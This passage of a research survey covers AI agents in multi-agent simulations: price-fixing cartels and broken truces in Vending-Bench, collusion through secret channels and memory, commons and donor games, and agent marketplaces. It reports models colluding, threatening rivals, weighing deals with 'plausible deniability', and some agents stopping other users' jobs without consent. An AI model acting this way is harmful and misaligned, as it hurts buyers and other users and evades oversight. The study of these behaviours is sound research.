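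Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, and that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. In one case Opus 4.8 accepted a deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed price. A price war is the punishment that sustains collusion in the four-seller example.

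In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* compared Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

Because five runs are very few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. The share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

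In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each paid $1.50 for a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others had agreed. The cut reduced Sol's 65-cent margin by one cent and gave it a chance to take its rivals' customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke truces.

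The structure of the contest encourages such betrayals. On the last day of the simulated year, nobody can punish a price cut, and agents that expect a betrayal that day have less reason to cooperate the day before. If only the most profitable agents survive, agents also have a reason to betray a cartel because an equal share of its profits would not put them ahead. The Arena may therefore understate how long a cartel would last in a market with no end date. But a threat of shutdown may also push models towards tactics they would avoid under gentler instructions.

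The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a deal that could pass as "market stabilization". It might be more careful if real customers were paying the higher prices, but these runs can't show that.

### Anthropic's explanation through training

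Anthropic traced the cartels and other misconduct in the Arena to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It removed that training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that misconduct such as lying about refunds then stopped, but price-fixing only became less frequent. The price-fixing result contradicts Anderson, who writes that the behaviours disappeared.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The two models presumably differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of the training. But Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and it implies that training an agent to protect itself from being cheated may also make it more willing to cheat others.

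According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 seemed to decline unethical actions to avoid the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity in similar situations. If newer models respond mainly to consequences, a written ban may do little unless someone enforces it.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms that sell several products can collude by dividing the market, so each concentrates on different products and faces little competition. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that language models would do this without communicating directly.

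The new study tested six pairs of agents. Three pairs used the same model twice, and three combined different models. Each pair played under three regimes, with 90 runs per regime in total:

- **Ungoverned:** the firms faced only the market's ordinary incentives.
- **Constitutional:** the prompt also contained a written prohibition on collusion.
- **Institutional:** a public rulebook stated which evidence of coordination would lead to which penalties, and how a firm could return to good standing. Software applied the rules and kept a permanent log, but did not alter the firms' decisions.

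Severe collusion occurred in 50% of ungoverned runs and 5.6% of institutional runs. The average score on the study's collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement.

The four-seller example suggests why penalties might work better. If δ is 0.9, staying in the cartel is worth 2,500 to each seller and undercutting is worth about 1,000. A sentence in the prompt changes neither amount. But if an authority took an average of 160 from each colluding seller every round, staying in would be worth only 900, so undercutting would pay more.

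This solution requires an authority, such as a marketplace, that can see market results and impose penalties. The software judged firms by market outcomes, and the study measured collusion in a similar way, so some firms may also have learned to avoid the warning signs without competing much harder. Collusion is even harder to detect if agents hide signals to one another in harmless-looking messages or in the prices and quantities they choose.

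### What agents do with a private channel

Agents that are supposed to be on the same team can also collude. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. The agents shared a goal, but each also received credit for its own part of the result.

The researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the outcome with runs in which all agents used one public channel. They measured each agent's regret, or how much more credit it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than the other agents'.

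| Result with a secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages looked clearly more collusive to an AI judge | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the first column as evidence of unprompted collusion, but the count of 11 is weak evidence on its own. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would show a gain about a third of the time, and 15 or more would do so about 1% of the time.

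A private channel also lets two agents communicate more, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of this extra communication from the effect of secrecy. In their example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which a manager might consider good teamwork.

Comparing the agents' messages with their actions is more useful. Some pairs gained an advantage although their messages looked innocent, and others discussed a collusive plan without carrying it out. A competition authority that read only the messages could therefore miss some cartels and accuse pairs that never raised a price. Sol's broken price floor illustrates the second problem.

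### Whether collusion outlives its cause

Q-learning programs tend to stop colluding when they are paired with a new rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with. Cahyono tested whether collusion between language models is equally easy to disrupt.

Two agents checked code, then each had to accept or reject the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it had seen the other's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and each message could hold only 200, so following the rules meant rejecting everything. But a correct judgement of the other agent's work earned 10 points, and the work was usually sound, so accepting it tended to earn more points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

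After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and replayed the next few episodes under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
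| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents' memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that had received no reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and the agents' memories sustained it. Deleting only part of those memories usually did not end it.

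Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new one. When there was no reward, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, but its experienced partner still accepted it in 56–99% of cases, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even if the newcomer used a different model. It re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs.

Removing the message limit was the most effective remedy that left the agents' memories intact. The agents could then read the full logs, and they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

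"Collusion" may be too strong a word for what these agents did. They had a rule they could not follow and found a workable substitute, which Cahyono accepts was a reasonable adaptation at first. A price cartel is motivated by extra profit, not by the need to replace an unworkable rule. The finding about memory seems more likely to apply to pricing. A company that replaced one of two colluding pricing agents, or changed its incentives, might find that the other agent's record of past prices was enough to revive the collusion, though nobody has yet shown this in a market.

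### How far the experiments resemble real markets

Most of the experiments have only a few sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1. According to Cahyono's summary, collusion declined as the number of sellers grew, although unevenly. That agrees with the theory, in which the threshold rises with the number of sellers. But Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, and many real markets have fewer sellers than that. A motorway exit, for example, may have only two petrol stations.

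The sellers in these studies are also unusually alike. Keppo and colleagues point out that earlier work typically used identical or nearly identical agents. Differences between sellers can make a cartel much harder to sustain. If one of the four sellers has a weight of only 0.6, an equal share of the cartel is worth 625 to it, less than the 1,000 it would get from undercutting. The others could persuade it to stay by leaving it 40% of sales, but each of them would then have 20% and would need a weight of at least 0.8 to stay. Sellers would struggle to arrange such a split without communicating.

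A single seller that refuses to join a cartel can stop it. If one of the four sellers always charges 11, buyers will pay 11 whatever the other three charge. GPT-5.5's refusals in the Arena suggest that some models might stop cartels this way. But pairs of different models also divided markets in the Cournot study, and real firms may choose similar agents if they all buy from one popular supplier.

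Instructions that mention only profit are another weakness. A real company would presumably tell its agent to obey the law and would have a reputation to protect. The Cournot study gives some reason to doubt that this instruction would be enough, and Fish and colleagues' work suggests that ordinary business language can raise prices by accident. Both studies used artificial markets, though, and a company that tested its agent before using it might do better.

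New rivals could also break a cartel if they chose to undercut it, but experiments with language models have generally kept the same sellers throughout each run. With the four sellers charging 20, a newcomer with the same costs could charge 15, take all 100 sales and earn 500 in one round. If its agent joined the cartel instead, the five sellers would earn 200 each, and the threshold would rise only to 0.8. If staying in business cost each seller 100 a round, newcomers could keep joining until there were ten sellers, and buyers would still pay 20.

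The experiments show that capable models can come to collude with little or no prompting, but not how often this would happen in real markets. Sellers' agents can collude even if every buyer is a person, so the small number of purchases that agents make does little to reduce the risk.

### Collusion without a human agreement

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements, and high prices alone generally do not violate it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. Sellers that watch one another's public prices and independently decide not to undercut them generally violate neither. A court would also struggle to order a remedy, because it would have to tell each seller to ignore its rivals' prices or decide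 the right price itself.

Owners who agree on a price and tell their agents to charge it are in the same position as if they had used no software, because the agents only carry out the owners' agreement.

The private messages in Anthropic's game are less straightforward. They resemble an ordinary cartel's negotiations, and an investigator could read the terms, but no person asked for the agreement and the owners might not know about it. A court could hold companies responsible for their agents' actions, as companies often are for what their employees do at work. It could also decide that an agreement requires intent by a person or company, which would leave buyers with high prices and no one clearly at fault.

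Price-matching through a public board is the hardest case to address under existing rules, because human sellers could generally do the same thing legally. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a body of legal scholarship on how algorithms blur the line between parallel conduct and agreement. Tacit collusion may be rare among people because they find it difficult to coordinate without talking. This legal gap would matter more if AI agents could collude tacitly with ease in many markets at once.

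Intent to collude may be hard to prove from a company's instructions. The prompts in the 2024 experiment contained a request for long-run profit and nothing about an understanding with rivals. The agent's reasoning might reveal more. Fable 5 wrote that a pricing deal could have "plausible deniability", which would look damaging in an executive's email. But the phrase would be evidence of how the model reached its decision, and a court might not accept it as evidence of what the owner wanted.

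Regulators could avoid the question of intent by acting on market outcomes, as the software in the Cournot study did. They would then need a reliable way to tell collusion from competition, and matching prices alone are not enough.

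## Simulations of cooperation and conflict among language-model agents

In a pricing game, agents that cooperate harm the buyers. Other simulations give agents tasks in which people would want them to cooperate, such as leaving enough fish in a shared lake or dividing a computing budget, and measure how often they do.

A reusable simulation of this kind, called a testbed, gives each agent a role, a goal and a memory of earlier events. Agents act and talk at set points in a fixed sequence of rounds. An ordinary program, called the environment, tracks the simulated world and updates it after each round. The testbed scores each agent as well as the group, because the group's total can be high even when one agent took nearly everything.

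### One month in a simulated fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a testbed that several later studies reuse. Five agents running on the same model share a lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish and refills like the five boats' lake, but monthly instead of seasonally. One month might go as follows.

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch. Suppose they choose 10, 10, 12, 13 and 20 tonnes.
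2. The environment carries out all five decisions at once. The total catch is 65 tonnes, which leaves 35.
3. The environment reveals who caught what, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language. Four of them might ask the fifth to take less.
4. The remaining 35 tonnes double to 70, and the next month begins.

The sustainable catch is the most the group can take without leaving fewer fish for next month. If the stock is *h* and the total catch is *x*, the group needs 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, so *x* can be at most *h*/2. That limit was 50 tonnes in the first month, or 10 per agent, but it is only 35 in the second, or 7 per agent. If the agents repeat their first catches, they leave 5 tonnes, which grow to 10. In the third month they request 65 tonnes from a lake that holds 10. According to *Kant-Q* (2026), which recreates the fishery, the program then gives out the fish one tonne at a time to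 random agents whose requests are not yet filled, until none are left.

GovSim also has a pasture, where agents decide how many sheep to graze, and a river, where factory owners decide how much to produce and therefore pollute. Both use the same arithmetic as the fishery, but agents did worse in them. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled because they had to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one.

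### Survival rates in 2024

Each model played 15 runs, five in each setting. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Successful runs | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 20–24 |

An agent that takes 10 units every month ends with 120. Most of the weakest models ended with about 20, because they used up the resource almost immediately. The differences among the top three models could easily be due to chance.

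Poor foresight explains these collapses better than greed does. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points out that language models seem excessively forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but fail to preserve shared resources. Poor foresight may also explain this contradiction, since a player can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without calculating how fast a shared resource replenishes.

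Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months, and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Successful runs fell from 8 to 5 of 15, which is weak evidence by itself, but the average total catch per agent also fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a very large first catch, then cut back after the others objected.

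Discussion seems to have helped the agents avoid overusing the resource. Without it, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22%. When they could talk, over half of their messages were negotiation, usually about a limit on each agent's catch.

Universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, also helped. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, giving the sustainable limit and saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. But the sentence also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of having that number. *Kant-Q* builds universalisation into a simple learning program that must choose one action for all five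 agents. Each agent caught the full 120 tonnes because the program couldn't favour one over the others.

### Newer models and self-made laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the fishery simulation with eight newer models and added a rule that each agent needs 7 tonnes a month to live and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Five agents need 35 tonnes a month, and a full lake can supply 50.

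The lake's fish stock lasted 12 months in 29 of 40 runs, and in 21 of those no agent starved. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because of the new rule and because Rehm used only the fishery, GovSim's easiest setting. None of the eight models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents emptied the lake of fish in under three months on average, while GPT-5.4 Mini kept everyone alive in all five of its runs. Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, and their lake always survived, but they caught so little that fewer than two of the five agents were usually left at the end.

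In another version, agents could write laws, such as a limit on catches, as short computer programs and enact them by majority vote. The number of runs without starvation rose from 21 to 30 out of 40. That result is suggestive but would not be statistically significant after Rehm's correction for testing six comparisons.

Laws did little good once the lake had shrunk too far to feed five agents. Only 1 of 40 groups then avoided starvation. Giving the group a 100-tonne reserve raised this to 11, as did letting the agents reason at greater length. Ten of the groups with a reserve kept all five members, whereas every successful group with longer reasoning had expelled somebody. Rehm's main score counts expulsion as a success because the expelled agent did not starve.

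More reasoning does not reliably make agents cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where everyone benefits from a common fund whether or not they pay into it.

### Generosity over ten generations

A cooperative group may not stay cooperative as new agents replace old ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, which Hammond and colleagues later cited. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, the program pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair may give units to the other, who receives double the amount. If a donor gives away 5 of its 10 units, the recipient has 20 and the pair's total rises from 20 to 25. But the donor has lost 5 units, and the recipient can't repay them because the two never meet again.

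Donors can still benefit from a good reputation. Each donor sees what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The average holding reaches 30,720 units after 12 rounds if everyone always gives everything, and stays at 10 if nobody gives.

The six richest agents then survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game. This continues for ten generations.

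Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups grew richer on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little, and GPT-4o groups became less generous. But two of the five Claude groups failed to build up cooperation. The first generations in those two groups gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their units, compared with 50–54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses if initial generosity falls below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

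It is also unclear whether selecting the richest agents caused the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have risen even if the program had picked survivors at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses a different game and addresses this weakness by including a comparison without selection.

In a second version, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude groups became somewhat richer and Gemini groups much poorer, while the wealth of GPT-4o groups changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, destroying wealth on both sides each time, while Claude agents punished in fewer than 0.1%. The Claude groups' gains may have come from the threat of punishment or from chance.

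### Why larger groups are harder

The ranking of models in the donor game did not hold in a newer experiment. In Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Successful strategies spread through populations of 12 until only one type remained. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although the company's GPT-4o had come last in the donor game.

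In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for users who wanted either the common good or their own advantage. They then simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

One of their games shows why group size matters. Each of *n* players either keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 2 units, and if nobody does, each ends with 1, whatever the size of the group. But a contributor gets back 2/*n* of its own unit, which is 0.50 in a group of four and only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so players in larger groups have less incentive to contribute. Players also see only how many others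 contributed, so they cannot identify a free-rider and retaliate, as they could in a two-player game.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

Agents in GovSim and the donor game interacted only with others built on the same model and similar code. The Concordia contest, part of the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, tested agents with partners their designers had never seen. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

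Concordia is open-source software in which agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language and a "game master" program decides what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported the release of a second version in August 2025. Twenty-five teams submitted entries to the contest that the foundation sponsored with Google DeepMind. They wrote the code around the language model, for instance to manage its memory, but all had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, which kept richer teams from buying an advantage.

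| Scenario | What makes cooperation difficult |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. |
| Pub | Friends want to meet but prefer different pubs, and one may close unexpectedly. |
| Haggling | Merchants want a good price but lose out if they reach no deal. |
| Strike | Workers win higher wages only if enough of them strike, but each loses pay by striking. |
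| Two villages | Elders must agree on a defence against raiders and satisfy their own villagers. |

Teams could practise on public versions of these scenarios, but the organisers scored them on 14 hidden ones. In "resident" tests, copies of a team's entry formed the majority and were joined by a few unfamiliar agents, some of them uncooperative. This showed whether the copies could keep cooperating. In "visitor" tests, the entry was in the minority and had to work out the habits of an established group.

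The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries clearly outperformed a standard "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best entries and the rational agent. In the transcripts, some agents also lost track of their goals or acted selfishly.

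Gemma 2 9B sometimes produced irrelevant text, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The drop between practice and the final test may be more informative. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned their agents to partners they knew. A company that tests its agent only against its own partners could make the same mistake.

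### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used much stronger models on tasks closer to ordinary work. They compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios, users shared one of four things:

- **A computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers have more jobs than the budget can cover overnight.
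- **A software release:** four programmers want their fixes included before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all of them.
- **A clinic's calendar:** urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full.
- **A group order or booking:** friends share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them has a particular request.

For the first three settings, the table gives the average result as a share of the best possible outcome. The team agents could message one another.

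| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, coordinators fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as teams did.

Paliskara and colleagues found several causes. In managing the computing budget, no agent seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a test that measured only the group's total would have rewarded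 it.

When Opus 5 teams at the clinic failed to book a patient in time, missing information was often not the cause. In 80% of the failures where the patient's details had arrived over several calls, one agent still ended up with all the relevant facts. Messaging didn't reliably help either. Teams successfully booked 70% of patients when their agents could message one another, and 81% when they could not but could still read shared notes.

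For group orders, the most important factor was timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had read it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. The researchers added a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, then repeated the runs in which Opus 5 had failed. The request succeeded in 73% of these repeats, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated the same runs without the check.

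Teams of four and eight did even better with a leader told to maximise the value of completed jobs than with a coordinator. At the clinic, three extra instructions, including one not to divert urgent patients to other services, lifted Opus 5 teams to 95% and Sonnet 5 teams to 92%. Both figures were higher than those for teams with coordinators, although a coordinator given similar instructions might also have improved.

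The coordinator sees every request and can act on all of them, so the gap measures how much is lost by dividing information and authority, as well as the effect of any conflict between users. Colleagues could avoid much of the loss from this division by sharing an agent or appointing a leader, but a traveller and a hotel probably could not, because neither would trust an agent that also served the other.

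### Wording, familiar games and missing stakes

Small changes to a prompt can change how a simulated society behaves. In one of Rehm's tests, agents belonged to a group that the lake could not feed, and they voted on a law that would remove the voter from the group. With no comment added to the prompt, 34% of votes were in favour. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that changing the format of an agent's persona also altered cooperation and payoffs, by amounts that varied between models.

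Interaction might magnify these effects, because one agent's changed behaviour influences the next agent's choice. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes measuring how much a change of wording shifts a model's cooperation, first against opponents that follow fixed rules and then against another copy of itself. If the second shift is larger, interaction has amplified the effect.

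Models' training data probably also includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, so they may repeat a textbook answer. Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment offers some evidence on this. The prompt in one version described the prisoner's dilemma openly, while the prompt in another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over a population when they started as two-thirds of it.

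| Model | Game described openly | Game disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% |

Aggressive strategies did better when the game was disguised for all four models, as one would expect if the models cooperate more when they recognise the game. But the models also had to translate their strategies for the disguised game back into moves in the original, and that step may explain some of the difference.

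Some models may not understand the rules. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models' comprehension of a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a pot or pass. Most answered correctly more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini and two other small models did so less than 23% of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini did best in Rehm's ordinary fishery and was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. It might have understood those games better, but cooperative behaviour alone doesn't prove that it did.

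Agents may also behave differently because they know that nothing is at stake. Claude Fable 5 recognised that its pricing contest was a simulation, and a donor game is even easier to recognise as one because the agent reads the rules. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number to see whether higher stakes change behaviour. The test can show whether agents respond to larger numbers, but the payoffs are still only points. An agent handling a user's real money might be more careful or more selfish, and these games give little reason to expect one over the other.

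A model's rank on one test poorly predicts its rank on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four safety tests and found almost no agreement between the rankings (a score of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). Those tests covered topics such as misuse and prompt injection, so rankings in social dilemmas could be more stable, though the reversal between the donor game and Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

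### Checking simulations against real agents

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated groups matched the overall course of human cooperation, but their members were more alike than people are and responded differently to one another's choices. Such a simulation may therefore be unreliable for predicting what would happen if the rules or the membership changed.

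Researchers would need to compare simulations with deployed agents before using the simulations to predict how AI agents will behave. The results of GovSim, the donor game, the Concordia contest and *Worse Together* come from simulations alone. For a convincing comparison, researchers would use the same models, tools and instructions as the real system, vary the wording to see whether the result holds, and state their prediction before anyone looks at the real data.

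GovSim's survival rates would be hard to check this way, because no real resource follows its rules. The settings in *Worse Together* are more promising. Paliskara and colleagues point out that several people's agents can already add items to one group order on the delivery service DoorDash. Such a service could require agents to read their messages before checkout in a random half of its group orders, then measure whether users got what they asked for more often and whether the improvement roughly matched the simulation's prediction.

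## Trial marketplaces where agents trade for people

Microsoft and Anthropic have each built a marketplace with agents on both sides of every sale. Microsoft's is a simulation in which invented customers buy from invented businesses. In Anthropic's, agents haggled over employees' belongings, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

### How Magentic Marketplace works

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one market and building contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as live music or parking.

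Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The purchase takes four steps.

1. The customer's agent writes a search query, and the marketplace returns restaurants' names and descriptions, ten to a page.
2. The agent messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and seating.
3. A restaurant's agent answers and can send a proposal that lists the items, quantities and price.
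4. The customer's agent checks for new messages. To accept a proposal, it sends a payment that carries the proposal's identifier.

The customer's agent decides how many restaurants to contact and how long to wait for their replies.

Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price paid. For a customer who wants flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating, *V* is $22 if flautas cost $11 on average. Paying $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 12, while paying $9 at one without it scores −9, which is worse than buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. It leaves out the sellers, so each dollar a customer overpays lowers it by a dollar, even though the restaurant gains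 that dollar.

With ordinary search, agents built on the leading models achieved more welfare than a rule that always picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because the agents asked about each restaurant's features. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare, so their main difficulty was finding suitable sellers rather than talking to them.

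### More options and worse purchases

An agent can in principle compare far more sellers than a person would. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this helps by raising the number of search results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model. The table's message counts and the falls in welfare for GPT-4.1 and Gemini come from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study.

| Model | Fall in welfare from 3 to 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
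|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | Over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | About 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 10–15 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Contacting more sellers did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted nearly every seller and still lost a fifth of its welfare, while the two models that lost least contacted only a few. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that some models are better at guessing whom to ask, and that irrelevant conversations clutter the text an agent must track. Talking to more unsuitable sellers also makes it more likely that the first proposal to arrive is bad.

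A marketplace could respond by showing each agent only a few results. That would give whoever ranks the results a great deal of power over which businesses survive.

### The first offer and the best offer

The agents rarely waited for a second proposal, so a bad first one matters. With three competing proposals, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-4B chose the first 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 80%.

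Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but in their data GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. Both shares are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 choices. That sample is large enough to establish a strong preference but too small to measure it precisely.

Taking the first offer is sometimes harmless. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical, so customers lost nothing if the proposals were identical too. But an agent that pays at once cannot know whether a better offer is coming. If one restaurant offers a meal for $14 after one second and another offers the same meal for $10 after ten seconds, taking the first offer costs the user $4. Restaurants then have more reason to invest in fast replies than in low prices.

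A marketplace could remove the advantage of arriving first by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together. The check in *Worse Together* that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages worked similarly. The agent might still favour the proposal at the top of the list, though the evidence is mixed. The leading models in Microsoft's test chose almost evenly among search positions, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards the first option in a list. Shuffling the list for each agent would at least spread the benefit among sellers.

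The order in which options appear also complicates research on agents' preferences. *PriceBench* (2026) tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand. It treats the first-proposal effect as a problem that must be ruled out for each model, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the model chose a hotel for its price or because it was listed first.

### Sellers that manipulate

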